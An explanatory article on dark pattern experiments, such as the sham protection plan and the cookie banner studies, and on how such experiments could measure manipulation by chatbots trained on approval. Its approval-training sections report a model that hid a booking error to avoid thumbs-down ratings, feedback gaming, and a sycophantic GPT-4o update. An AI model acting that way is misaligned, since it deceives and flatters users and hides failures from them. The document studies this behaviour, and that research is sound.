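# Using dark pattern experiments to measure manipulation by AI systems trained on human approval

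## What do dark pattern experiments measure, and why apply them to AI?

A dark pattern experiment measures how much the design of a screen changes what people choose. Researchers prepare several versions of the same offer, randomly show each person one of them, and count how many people accept each version. The method comes from research on shopping and privacy screens. It may also suit chatbots, because developers train many of them on the approval of users or paid raters, and people sometimes approve of a reply for bad reasons.

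One such screen offers a data protection and credit monitoring plan, with a free trial followed by a monthly fee. The two choices are "Accept and continue (recommended)", in bold, and "Other options". A person who wants to decline has to pick "Other options" and work through two more screens. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) used this screen in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, which reports the best-known experiments in the field. *Deceptive Patterns*, a book by the designer Harry Brignull, shows the screen next to the plain version, where the choices are "Accept" and "Decline".

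In the chatbot case, a user asks a booking assistant for a trip to New York, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The chatbot replies, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" and does not mention the error. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports replies of this kind from a language model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings came from simulated users, who tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot mentioned an error.

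The first person can still refuse the plan, and the second can still insist on the trip. But the wording makes one choice easier or more attractive than it would otherwise be, and that choice raises a number someone is tracking (sign-ups for the screen, good ratings for the chatbot).

### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that pushes users towards a choice that serves the designer and that they would probably not otherwise make. The name comes from Brignull (2010), *Dark Patterns*, a blog post that asked other designers for examples. Brignull wanted a word for designs that trick people through careful work and a good grasp of psychology, unlike ordinary bad design, which comes from laziness or mistakes, and outright scams, which are clumsy and easy to spot. His examples included airlines that added insurance to the customer's basket unasked, and mailing lists that required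 a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe. He later wrote, in Deceptive Patterns' *Types of deceptive pattern*, that he chose his category names to be memorable and never built a rigorous classification.

The table lists the main types of dark patterns, with examples from Strahilevitz's 2022 presentation to California's privacy agency, *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*.

| Type | How it works | Example |
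|---|---|---|
| Preselection | The designer fills in the answer beforehand, and many people leave it as it is | "Accept" comes already selected |
| Obstruction | Refusing takes more steps or more time than accepting | "Other options" leads to two information screens with 15-second countdown timers |
| Hidden information | The attractive part of the offer is prominent and the cost is not | The text promises a free month; the price sits at the foot of the page in small grey type |
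| Confirmshaming | The wording of the refusal makes the person who refuses look foolish or careless | "I don't care about protecting my data or credit history" |
| Trick question | Confusing wording leads people to give the opposite of the answer they mean | "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection...?" |
| Nagging | The same request keeps interrupting the user | An app repeatedly asks people who turned off location tracking to turn it on |

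Researchers disagree about what makes a design a dark pattern. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) compares 19 definitions from academic papers, regulators and legislation. Eight of them involve the designer's intent, and only four involve harm to users. The disagreement over intent matters for AI because a chatbot can give a pushy reply that no developer wrote or foresaw. Such a reply would fall outside Luguri and Strahilevitz's definition, which covers interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse or manipulate users. California's privacy statute, as Strahilevitz quotes it, refers to a design's "substantial effect" on users' autonomy and choice. Researchers can test for an effect experimentally without establishing what anyone intended.

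### Random assignment

Dark patterns are common, and companies are unlikely to keep designs that don't benefit them. In a presentation, Strahilevitz treats this as a reason to suspect that dark patterns work, but not as proof.

Researchers need random assignment to show that a screen caused more people to sign up. Suppose a company introduces a pushier screen the week after a widely reported data breach, and more people buy its protection plan. Either the screen or the breach could have caused the increase. If the company instead assigns each visitor to the old or new screen at random, the two groups will be similar on average in age, income, fear of identity theft and traits that nobody recorded, and news of the breach will reach both alike. Small differences will remain by chance, and statistical tests estimate how large a gap in acceptances chance could plausibly produce. If the observed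 gap is larger, the screen is the likely cause, because it is the only thing the researchers varied.

The result is a choice shift, the difference between how often people pick an option under one condition and how often they pick it under a comparison condition, called the baseline. If 10% of people accept on the plain screen and 15% accept on the pushier one, the choice shift is 5 percentage points. Each person sees only one version, so nobody can tell which of the people who accepted on the pushier screen would have declined on the plain one.

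Companies run the same kind of experiment on their own customers and call it A/B testing. In *Dark Patterns*, Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues (2020) trace dark patterns to three older trends: deceptive retail, the use of behavioural research to steer choices, and "growth hacking", the craft of winning users fast. A/B testing let designers turn vague psychological principles into effective screen designs. It can also produce a dark pattern that nobody intended. In the article's example, a team tries a smaller "Sponsored" label on its search advertisements, and clicks go up. If the team judges designs by clicks, it keeps the smaller label without having to ask whether users clicked because they no longer noticed they were looking at an advertisement.

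### Approval training

Approval training makes an AI model more likely to produce outputs that people, or other models standing in for them, rate highly or respond to well. It comes late in a chatbot's development, after the model has learned to produce text from a large body of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The developer gives the model a prompt, scores its responses, and updates it to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, then repeats this with other prompts. The score can combine signals including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In the common version called reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a separate model to people's ratings and then use its predictions as the score.

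Training on human approval raises the average rating that a model's responses receive. The rating doesn't include the reason the rater liked a response. If a correct answer and a flattering answer please the rater equally, they get the same rating, and training reinforces them equally.

Training on human approval resembles A/B testing. A company shows visitors different versions of a screen and keeps the one that sells best. In training, raters score different replies, and the model is adjusted to produce more of the kind they rate highest. Both processes select for a human reaction, regardless of what caused it. If pressure or false impressions reliably produce that reaction, the process will tend to favour them, whether or not any designer or model intended to manipulate anyone. A model trained this way may get good ratings by influencing or deceiving raters instead of serving them well,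 which Williams and colleagues call feedback gaming.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that systems trained on human approval likely have an incentive to win it by any available means. For example, they suggest that an authoritative tone might lead raters to approve of wrong answers. But they add that a model may never act on this incentive, because the training may be too short, the data too limited, or the model too weak to find the replies that would win approval this way. The parallel with A/B testing is therefore a reason to test whether models learn to steer people, but the evidence that training produces this behavior has to come from experiments on models.

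In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that was markedly sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI said the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, the developers had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. In an A/B test before launch, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response, and began to withdraw it within days.

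OpenAI thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, but it made several changes at once and its account does not separate their effects. The A/B test compared versions of the model on real users, as a dark pattern experiment would, but it missed the fault because it mainly tracked signs of whether users liked the model. A model that pleases people too much does well on that measure, so an experiment meant to catch this fault has to measure something other than approval.

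It is harder to decide what to count for a model than for a screen. The designer of the data protection screen wants users to make a known purchase, so researchers know in advance to count acceptances. A model trained on approval has no product of its own to sell. It pushes users towards whatever they will reward, which can differ from one user to the next. Imagine 200 people deciding on a purchase, half of them leaning towards it and half against. With a neutral assistant, 60 of those leaning towards it buy, as do 40 of those leaning against. With an assistant that backs each person's existing leaning, the numbers are 80 and 20. Total sales are 100 in both cases, so the overall choice shift is zero, although the second assistant has altered at least 40 decisions. Researchers would see this only if they had asked people about their leanings beforehand.

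### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Even a clear shift in people's choices doesn't show what kind of influence caused it, and people use several words for influence loosely. Rational persuasion gives people reasons to weigh, such as what a plan covers and what it costs. Coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option, as when a bank threatens to close the account of any customer who refuses the plan. Deception is an attempt to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false, such as that only three free trials remain. A nudge is a deliberate, subtle and non-coercive change in how a choice is presented, meant to help people choose better, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Manipulation is, roughly, influence short of coercion that bypasses a person's reasoning through trickery or pressure.

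The last definition combines three rival accounts of manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes along with the problems of each. Research on AI mostly uses a version of the first, which treats manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user, and Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. The New York reply fits this account well, since the user knows neither about the failed booking nor about the ratings behind the question. Some dark patterns fit badly because users can see them. Nagging is obvious, and anyone can read the guilt trip in a confirmshaming button. The encyclopedia raises the same difficulty about nagging and guilt trips between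 people, which most of us would call manipulative although they happen in plain view. So a test for AI manipulation that looked only for hidden influence would miss tactics that the dark pattern literature has included from early on.

The other terms also overlap. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as only one kind of manipulation, because people can also manipulate with the truth. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can bring up recent crashes. Nudges and dark patterns can use the same technique. A preselected answer can increase the number of registered organ donors, and it can also lead people to buy insurance they did not want. Measuring how much people's choices changed would not distinguish a nudge from a dark pattern, and there is disagreement about whether the test of manipulation should be the changed choice, the person's welfare or the way the influence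 worked.

Luguri and Strahilevitz argued from their experiments that if companies use A/B tests to find the screens that sell, courts and regulators can use similar tests to find screens so manipulative that the law should forbid them. They had in mind fixed screens that lead to a known purchase. Could the same method, with participants randomly assigned to talk to one model or another, show that a model trained on human approval has learned to steer people?

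## How did the best-known dark pattern experiments work?

Luguri and Strahilevitz ran two experiments, each on a large sample of American adults that roughly matched the online population in age, race, gender, education and region. Unlike a company running an A/B test, they had no customers and nothing to sell, so they invented a product and tried to convince participants that their own money was at stake.

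### The sham protection plan

In Study 1, the survey company Dynata recruited people for what looked like a survey about privacy. Participants gave their age, education, income, postcode, telephone number and length of time at their address. They then took a short personality test and answered questions about what companies should be allowed to do with personal data. The researchers dropped people who finished implausibly fast or slowly, failed an attention check or admitted to not taking the survey seriously, which left 1,963 participants.

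After about ten minutes, participants saw a message that the software was calculating their "privacy propensity score". Everyone then read that they had a heightened concern about privacy, whatever they had answered. The next message said that, for this reason, the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan with the country's largest identity theft prevention company. The first six months would be free. After that, the company would send a monthly bill to their home address, which the researchers claimed to have worked out from their earlier answers and internet connection. The stated fee was $2.99 a month for some participants and $8.99 for others. Participants could decline the plan immediately or cancel it at any time.

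The plan did not exist, and the researchers held no card or bank details. They had asked for postcodes and telephone numbers only to make the story about the address believable, and they deleted the answers. Their university's ethics board approved the deception after they explained that they would not keep identifying information and would tell participants the truth at the end of the survey. Anyone who closed the survey during the offer would have left before being told.

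How well the results apply to real purchases depends on whether participants believed they would be billed. Someone who expects a bill has a reason to refuse an unwanted plan, even if refusing is tedious, but someone who suspects that a survey can't bill them may accept just to finish sooner.

### Three versions of the offer

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the offer. People in the control group chose between "Accept" and "Decline", and either choice was final.

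The mild version kept the control text but offered a preselected "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". People who picked "Other options" reached a second screen, where they could accept the plan or choose "I do not want to protect my data or credit history". Those who still refused reached a third screen, where they had to select a suggested reason, such as "My credit rating is already bad", type their own, or change their minds and sign up.

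The aggressive version began with the same two screens. People who refused on both then faced up to three pages about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown before they could move on. Each page let them accept the plan or ask to read more, but had no button for refusing. People who reached the end of the third page without accepting then saw the question "Are you sure you want to decline this free identity theft protection?", with the answers "Yes" and "No, cancel". A person in a hurry might click "No, cancel" to get rid of the plan, but that answer accepted it. People who clicked "Yes" still had to give their reason for refusing.

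| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 73 of 644 (11.3%) | 155 of 600 (25.8%) | 217 of 518 (41.9%) |
| Quit during the offer | No opportunity | 9 | 65 |
| Acceptance rate if quitting counts as refusing | 11.3% | 25.5% | 37.2% |
| Mood (1 = happy and relaxed, 7 = aggravated) | 2.96 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Wrote an angry comment | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = completely free) | 6.21 | 5.81 | 4.74 |
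| Interest in a follow-up study (7 = extremely interested) | 4.46 | 4.11 | 3.97 |

The mild screens produced a choice shift of 14.5 percentage points and the aggressive screens one of 30.6 points. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The mild rate was 2.28 times the control rate, an increase of 128%, and the aggressive rate was 3.71 times the control rate, an increase of 271%. The article mistakenly reports these increases as 228% and 371%.

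The main acceptance rates leave out people who quit during the offer. In the aggressive group, 65 people quit, about 11% of those who saw the offer, compared with 1.5% in the mild group. They gave up their payment for a survey they had nearly finished. Counting them as refusals probably best reflects what they wanted, and it lowers the aggressive group's acceptance rate to 37.2%, still more than three times the control rate. But according to the cover story, they were already enrolled, and closing the browser would not have removed them. A real company using these screens could have billed them along with everyone who accepted, which would bring enrolment in the aggressive group to 48%.

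The gap between the mild and aggressive groups is less certain than the gap between either group and the control group. Both groups saw the same first screen, but 19.2% of the mild group and 24.2% of the aggressive group accepted on it, counting people who quit as refusals. So about five points of the twelve-point gap in final acceptance arose before the two versions differed, presumably by chance.

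### Why Study 1 cannot rank the tactics

The first screen accounted for 75.5% of acceptances in the mild group and 65% in the aggressive group. In the aggressive group, the three information pages accounted for another 19% and the confusing final question for 11%. Almost nobody accepted on the screen that asked for a reason. The first screen may therefore seem to have contained the strongest tactic and the last one the weakest.

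The design doesn't support that conclusion, because everyone saw the screens in the same order and stopped once they accepted. In the mild group, 35 people accepted on the second screen, where the option to refuse was worded to induce guilt. That is about 7% of those who reached it, but everyone who reached it had just resisted the first screen. The same wording might have moved many more people if it had come first. Luguri and Strahilevitz also suspected that some people recognised the opening screen from other websites, expected a struggle and gave in at once to save time. If so, some of the acceptances attributed to the first screen were caused by the expectation of later ones.

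The first screen also changed several things at once. It preselected "Accept", labelled it as recommended and removed the direct way to decline. Together, these changes roughly doubled acceptance in Study 1, but the study can't show which of them caused the increase.

### Who got annoyed

A company that irritates its customers may lose them, so the researchers looked for signs of a backlash. The aggressive screens clearly caused one. People who saw them reported a worse mood and wrote angry comments about twice as often as the others. The true difference in mood is probably larger, because the mood question came at the end and the 65 people who quit never answered it.

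The mild screens had no detectable effect on mood or anger. But people in the mild group felt less free to refuse than the control group, and they were less interested in taking part in another study by the same researchers, which is the experiment's closest measure of whether a customer would come back. Strahilevitz therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that mild dark patterns are the most insidious kind because they sell the plan without putting people off.

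The bad mood in the aggressive group came entirely from people who refused the plan. Those who accepted it were no more annoyed than those who accepted it in the control group. Asking people how they feel afterwards is therefore a poor way to find out whether a design pushed them into accepting, since the people it worked on may be content.

### Was the control rate a ceiling on demand?

Luguri and Strahilevitz describe the control group's 11.3% acceptance rate as an upper bound on the share of people who really wanted the plan. They give two reasons to think it overstates demand. First, participants believed they were already enrolled, and people dislike giving up something they have. Second, the plan was free for six months, and people tend to give too little weight to later costs and to trust that they will remember to cancel.

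Both of these would raise acceptance, but other features of the survey may have lowered it. The offer came unrequested from strangers who said they had traced the participant's home address, and a person who would buy such a plan from a bank might well refuse it here. The researchers were unsure whether ten minutes of questions about privacy had raised or lowered acceptance. The control rate also changed with the offer. In Study 2, which had a shorter free trial and mostly higher fees, 16.3% of people with some college education and 17.8% of those with a degree accepted in the control condition. The 11.3% is better read as the acceptance rate for one plain offer than as an upper limit on demand.

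The authors point out that their comparison doesn't need an accurate estimate of demand, because the same influences acted on all three groups. They are right about whether the screens caused more acceptances within the survey, but this is less reassuring about real purchases. If people doubted they would ever be billed, they had less reason to resist, and the dark patterns may have swayed them more easily than they would sway paying customers.

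### Study 2: separating the tactics

Luguri and Strahilevitz first circulated their article in 2019. The version published in 2021 includes a second experiment, with 3,777 people, designed to compare individual tactics. It offered participants a similar plan that was free for one month and then cost either $8.99 or $38.99 a month.

The researchers varied the text of the offer and the buttons independently. They used five versions of the text and four of the buttons, and showed each person one of the 20 combinations at random. If the groups were about equal, each combination had fewer than 200 people, but each version of the text had about 750. Each version was shown with the same mix of buttons, so the researchers could compare the texts without the buttons distorting the result.

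| Text of the offer | What people saw | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A plain description of the plan | 14.8% |
| Hidden information | A free month in the main text, with the price in small grey type at the foot of the page | 30.1% |
| Social proof | A claim that 1,657 other participants had accepted in the last three weeks | Moderate increase |
| Confirmshaming | A refusal worded as not caring about one's data or credit history | Moderate increase |
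| Scarcity | A warning that only three trials were left and the offer would expire in 60 seconds | No increase |

Hiding the price in small print doubled acceptance. It also left people in a better mood than the control text did, perhaps because many of them thought they had received something free. Unlike nagging or obstruction, this tactic gave people nothing to resist. Those who missed the small print misunderstood the offer they were accepting.

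The scarcity warning also improved people's mood, perhaps because it opened by congratulating them on being selected, but it didn't sell more plans. Such warnings might still work in other settings. A shopper who wants the last pair of shoes could lose them by waiting, whereas few people taking a survey already wanted credit monitoring.

The four versions of the buttons were a plain choice between "Accept" and "Decline", the same choice with "Accept" preselected, the same choice with "Accept" labelled as recommended, and an obstructed choice between "Accept and continue" and "Other options". Some people who picked "Other options" got a simple yes-or-no question, and others first had to view two timed pages about identity theft. Obstruction was the most effective of the altered designs at getting people to accept. None of these designs had a significant effect on mood or on willingness to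 take part in later research, so this milder obstruction did not measurably anger people, unlike the aggressive screens in Study 1.

### Accepting without knowing it

About half the participants in Study 2 also got a trick question after making their choice. It asked whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan, so people who didn't want it had to answer "No". The share of this group accepting the plan rose from 19.2% before the question to 33.4% after it.

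The researchers then asked people whether they had accepted. Only half of those who had accepted said yes, or 16.7% of everyone who saw the trick question. Strahilevitz treats the other half as having signed up for a paid service without realising it.

The rise from 19.2% to 33.4% compares the same people before and after, and some may have changed their answers because they were asked twice. Repeating the offer in plain words to a second group would have shown how much of the rise came from the double negative. Still, the answers about awareness make confusion a much more likely cause than reconsideration, because people who had reconsidered would have known that they had accepted.

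This check is one of the most useful parts of the experiment because a count of acceptances lumps together people who gave in to pressure, people who liked the offer and people who misread the question. One extra question identified the last group.

The study provided much less evidence about regret, because nobody actually had to pay for a plan they didn't want. The closest measure was a question about cancelling. Among respondents, 73.7% said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the first month, and 21.1% said they definitely would. This suggests that few people wanted the plan at its full price. Strahilevitz thinks fewer people would probably have cancelled than said they would. This is plausible, since free trials make money from people who mean to cancel and forget.

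### Why the price made so little difference

Before the experiments, Strahilevitz, who works in law and economics, expected a higher fee to make people refuse more often and put up with more inconvenience to do so. Luguri, a psychologist, doubted it. In Study 1, tripling the fee had no statistically significant effect on acceptance in any of the three groups. In Study 2, 19.8% accepted at $8.99 a month and 17.3% at $38.99, which was also not a statistically significant difference.

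A non-significant result doesn't show that price had no effect. The gap in Study 2 was in the direction economists would expect, and the data are compatible with a true fall of about five points. Even that would be small for a fee more than four times as high, and much smaller than the effect of hiding the price.

People may have paid so little attention to the fee for several reasons, only some of which would apply to ordinary shopping. Luguri and Strahilevitz suggested that a free trial of an expensive service looks like a better gift than a free trial of a cheap one, which may have offset the larger bill later. People who planned to cancel during the trial also had no reason to care about the fee, and in Study 2 most respondents said they were likely to cancel.

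In *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer a more damaging explanation, which is that participants may not have believed they would ever pay. To make the cost more real in their own experiment, they asked people in the UK to review the website of an invented investment product, then offered them the chance to buy it, with a minimum investment of £10. Anyone who accepted went straight to a payment page, where many of those who had accepted after seeing a dark pattern stopped. Counting clicks on "accept" can therefore overstate how many people will pay. But the experiment didn't vary the price, so it supports the explanation for Luguri and Strahilevitz's result only indirectly. Taken together, the dark patterns still increased the number of people who went on to choose an amount to pay, so disbelief is unlikely to explain the whole effect of such designs.

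### Were less educated people easier to push?

Luguri and Strahilevitz predicted that dark patterns would work better on less educated people, and they report support for this in both studies. In Study 1, less educated people were significantly more likely to accept in the mild and aggressive groups, but not in the control group. When the researchers controlled for income and other characteristics, this relationship remained only in the mild group.

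Study 1 does not clearly show that dark patterns widen the gap in acceptance between education levels. The researchers estimated how strongly education predicted acceptance in each group, with negative numbers meaning that more educated people accepted less. The estimates were −0.11 for the control group, −0.19 for the mild group and −0.17 for the aggressive group. The control group's estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero or from the other two estimates. To show that the gap widened, the researchers would need to test the difference between the groups directly.

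Study 2 fits the prediction better. Acceptance rose from 7.2% in the control condition to 17.8% with dark patterns among people with a high school diploma or less, and from 17.8% to 22% among people with a degree. The least educated people were the least likely to accept the plan in both conditions, so "more susceptible" here means only that the designs changed their choices more.

In Study 1, conscientious people were less likely than others to accept the offer in the control and mild groups, but about as likely in the aggressive group. Strahilevitz and Luguri found this confusing, since careful people ought to cope best with a long series of awkward screens.

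Zac and colleagues expected to confirm the finding on education, but neither education nor income made a significant difference to how well the dark patterns worked on their 2,252 participants. They found only slight evidence that older people were more susceptible to some designs. The two teams used different products in different countries, and people in the British experiment had to opt in to a purchase instead of opting out of a plan. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, so it is still uncertain whether less education makes people more susceptible to dark patterns.

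## How large are the effects, and do they hold outside a survey?

In Luguri and Strahilevitz's first study, the mild screens raised acceptance from 11.3% to 25.8%. A researcher can correctly report that result as an increase of 14.5 percentage points, a ratio of 2.28, an odds ratio of 2.73 or a Cohen's h of 0.38. These measures would lead to different predictions for the same design in a setting with a different baseline acceptance rate, so anyone applying a survey result to a real website needs to know which measure it uses.

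### Four measures of one choice shift

Write p₀ for the acceptance rate in the baseline condition and p₁ for the rate under the tested design.

Statisticians call the choice shift, p₁ − p₀, the risk difference. Here it is 25.8 − 11.3 = 14.5 percentage points. The term comes from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness, but "risk" means only the share of people who have the outcome.

The risk ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀, is 25.8 ÷ 11.3 = 2.28, so people who saw the mild screens were a little over twice as likely to accept.

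The odds ratio compares odds instead of rates. The odds of accepting are the number of people who accept divided by the number who refuse, or p ÷ (1 − p). In the control group they were 11.3 ÷ 88.7 = 0.1274, about one acceptance for every eight refusals. In the mild group they were 25.8 ÷ 74.2 = 0.3477, about one for every three, so the odds ratio is 0.3477 ÷ 0.1274 = 2.73. Many statistical models of yes-or-no choices produce odds ratios, and readers often mistake them for risk ratios. The two are close when few people accept under either design, but the gap grows as acceptance becomes more common. The aggressive screens had an odds ratio of 5.66, but people who saw them were only 3.71 times as likely to accept as the control group.

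Cohen's h stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a change of a few points is easier to tell from chance than it would be near 50%. The formula is h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₀), with angles in radians. For the mild screens, this gives 1.066 − 0.686 = 0.38. A 5-point rise has an h of 0.29 if it is from 1% to 6%, but only 0.10 if it is from 50% to 55%. Jacob Cohen suggested treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, as a rough guide when there is no better basis for comparison.

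| Measure | Mild screens (11.3% to 25.8%) | Aggressive screens (11.3% to 41.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 14.5 points | 30.6 points |
| Risk ratio | 2.28 | 3.71 |
| Odds ratio | 2.73 | 5.66 |
| Cohen's h | 0.38 | 0.72 |

These figures use the rounded percentages. The raw counts give ratios that differ by about 0.02 at most.

### Why the starting rate matters

Suppose a company puts the mild screens on its own website, where 2% of visitors accept the plain offer. If the odds ratio of 2.73 carries over, acceptance rises to 5.3%, a gain of about 3 points. If 55% of visitors accept the plain offer, the same odds ratio raises acceptance to 76.9%, a gain of about 22 points. If 90% accept it, the gain is only 6 points, because few people are left to persuade.

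| Acceptance on the plain screen | Acceptance with an odds ratio of 2.73 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3% | 3.3 points |
| 11.3% | 25.8% | 14.5 points |
| 55% | 76.9% | 21.9 points |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 points |

The odds ratio may not carry over from the survey. Assuming that it does is convenient, and it never predicts a rate above 100%. A constant risk ratio can, since 2.28 times 55% is 125%. A constant risk difference would take the first company from 2% to 16.5%, more than eight times as many sales. That is hard to believe, because the screen little more than doubled sales in the survey.

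A ratio can also make a small effect look large when the starting rate is low. A design that raises acceptance from 0.1% to 0.5% makes people five times as likely to accept, but it changes the choice of only four people in a thousand. Both rates are therefore worth asking for when someone reports only a ratio.

### Cookie banners as a field test

The best evidence from outside surveys comes from cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors whether a website may store small tracking files in their browser. European law requires websites to get consent for most of these files. Researchers like the banners because the same choice appears on thousands of sites, people make it while trying to do something else, and it has a small but real effect on their privacy.

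Boxes ticked in advance produced the largest shift in choices in this literature. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) recorded how 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website responded to different consent notices over about four months. The visitors did not know at first that they were part of an experiment. One notice had a checkbox for each purpose, such as analytics or marketing. Of the people who made an all-or-nothing choice, 0.16% accepted everything when the boxes started empty, compared with 83.55% when they started ticked.

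That is a risk difference of 83 points, a risk ratio of over 500 and an odds ratio of over 3,000. The ratios mean very little, because 0.16% of 1,239 people is two people, and one more would have cut the risk ratio by a third. The 83-point difference leaves out visitors who ignored the notice or left, who were most of the roughly 4,000 shown each version. Among everyone who saw the notice with ticked boxes, somewhat under 30% accepted everything, compared with almost nobody who saw it with empty boxes.

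About as many people submitted an all-or-nothing answer when the boxes were ticked by default (1,380) as when they were empty (1,239). The simplest explanation is that most people pressed the button to get rid of the notice, and the website's default settings determined whether that counted as consent. If so, ticking the boxes in advance changed what people had agreed to without changing what they thought about tracking.

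Utz and colleagues checked their result against records of some 3 million choices on 2,000 websites, from Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent notices. On these sites, 5.6% of visitors accepted when no boxes were ticked in advance, and 98.8% accepted when all were. The websites chose their own settings, so the comparison was not randomised, but it makes it unlikely that the German shop's visitors were unusual.

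### Hiding the refusal

Many websites put an "accept all" button on the first page of their consent notice and "reject all" on a second page. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used consent notices from the main suppliers. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and only 12.6% made rejecting as easy as accepting.

Researchers asked 40 people in the United States to install a browser extension that added consent notices to the websites they normally visited. Each person saw each design several times. Removing "reject all" from the first page of the notice raised acceptance by 22 percentage points when the notice blocked the website and by 23 points when it was a banner along the edge. Blocking the website did not change the acceptance rate among people who answered, though people ignored the banner nearly four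 times as often as the blocking notice.

The sample was small, with forty people, mostly young and university-educated, recruited partly through a computer science mailing list. Nouwens and colleagues excluded eight others who said the study had affected their answers, including some who had accepted in order to supply more data. The researchers think their participants were better equipped than most people to understand the notices, so the figures may understate the effect on the public. That is possible, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

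A later experiment, *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), used the same idea on a larger scale. It analysed the choices of 563 American adults who installed a browser extension that showed one of six cookie banners, picked at random for each person and website. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites, then browsed as usual for a week. Where it could, the extension passed their choices on to the website's own consent form, so that clicking "reject" rejected the cookies.

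On the neutral banner, which showed every option in the same style, 65% accepted all cookies during the prompted visits and 61% during ordinary browsing. *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2024), an earlier draft, reported rates of 62% and about 55% from a sample of 656 people. The effects of the designs barely changed between the two versions of the paper.

Hiding "reject" behind a settings button had these effects:

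| | Prompted visits | Ordinary browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected all cookies on the neutral banner | 24% | 14% |
| Change in rejection | −17.8 points | −9.4 points |
| Change in acceptance | +8.3 points | +5.4 points |
| Change in closing the banner without choosing | +3.9 points | +1.9 points (could be chance) |

Hiding the reject button eliminated 74% of cookie rejections in the prompted visits and 67% in ordinary browsing. In percentage points, the effect was half as large outside the survey, mostly because fewer people rejected cookies during ordinary browsing even when the button was visible.

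The table also shows that the effect looks modest if researchers count only full acceptances, but large if they count rejections. In the prompted visits, full acceptances rose by less than half as much as rejections fell. Other people closed the banner, or opened the settings and accepted some kinds of cookie.

This probably also explains part of the gap between the 5 to 8 point increase in acceptance here and the 22 or 23 point increase in the smaller experiment. Farronato and colleagues put a cross in the corner of every banner, so a person who could not see "reject" could easily close the banner instead. A notice that blocks the page until the visitor answers gives them fewer ways to avoid accepting.

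Two further results suggest that the extra effort itself causes much of the effect. Hiding "accept" instead of "reject" reduced acceptance by 46 points in the prompted visits and 43 in ordinary browsing. Extra clicks deterred people from whichever option was hidden, and the effect was larger than when "reject" was hidden because many more people wanted to accept. The extra effort was also small. During ordinary browsing, people spent an average of 7.3 seconds on the neutral banner, and going through the settings added a little over half that time.

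The designs worked about equally well on famous and obscure websites. However, all the participants were American, and they had less practice with consent banners than Europeans because most American websites do not have to ask for consent. A January 2026 version of *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) reports a follow-up survey in which Europeans held similar attitudes to privacy and wanted similar controls. This is mildly reassuring, but the survey compared only opinions, and Europeans may still have learned where to look for the hidden button.

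### Colour and order

Visual changes had much smaller effects. Moving "accept" to the top of the list raised acceptance by 3.8 points during ordinary browsing and by 2 points in the prompted visits, though the 2-point rise could have been chance. When the other options were also greyed out, the increases were 3.1 and 3.5 points respectively, so the colours seem to have added little or nothing to the effect of the order.

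The effect was larger on the German shopping website. On a notice with "accept" as its only button, 50.8% of mobile visitors accepted when the button stood out in colour and 39.2% when it was a plain text link. The gap on desktop was about half as large, 26.9% against 21.1%. These visitors could ignore the notice and keep reading, and many did. Colour may have worked mainly by getting them to notice the button, which matters less on a banner that people must respond to before continuing.

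A test of notice position on the same website supports this reading. When the notice was in the bottom left corner, where it covered what people were trying to read, 37% of visitors responded to it. Fewer than 10% responded when it was a thin bar across the top or bottom of the screen.

A comparison can also miss a real effect when nearly everyone accepts anyway. In the first experiment in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021), most of the 228 participants agreed to all the requests. That left little room for defaults, colours or obstruction to increase acceptance, so a weak result there is little evidence of how the designs would affect people who usually refuse.

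### Can people resist if they try?

Someone who accepts tracking cookies may not care about them. To find out whether dark patterns also work on people who are trying to refuse, Matthew Kugler, Strahilevitz, Marshini Chetty and Chirag Mahapatra built a convincing imitation of a video streaming service and asked more than 1,500 people to sign up, which involved six privacy choices. The researchers told half the participants to choose as they normally would and the other half to protect their privacy as much as possible.

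*Designed to Deceive*, from the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science, reports that instructing people to refuse personalised advertising gave some protection, but that dark patterns still led significantly more people to consent. These patterns included obstruction, highlighted "accept" buttons and repeated requests to reconsider. The instruction also gave the researchers a standard for judging each choice. People who agree to personalised advertising may ordinarily want it, but those who agree after being told to refuse it have either made a mistake or given up.

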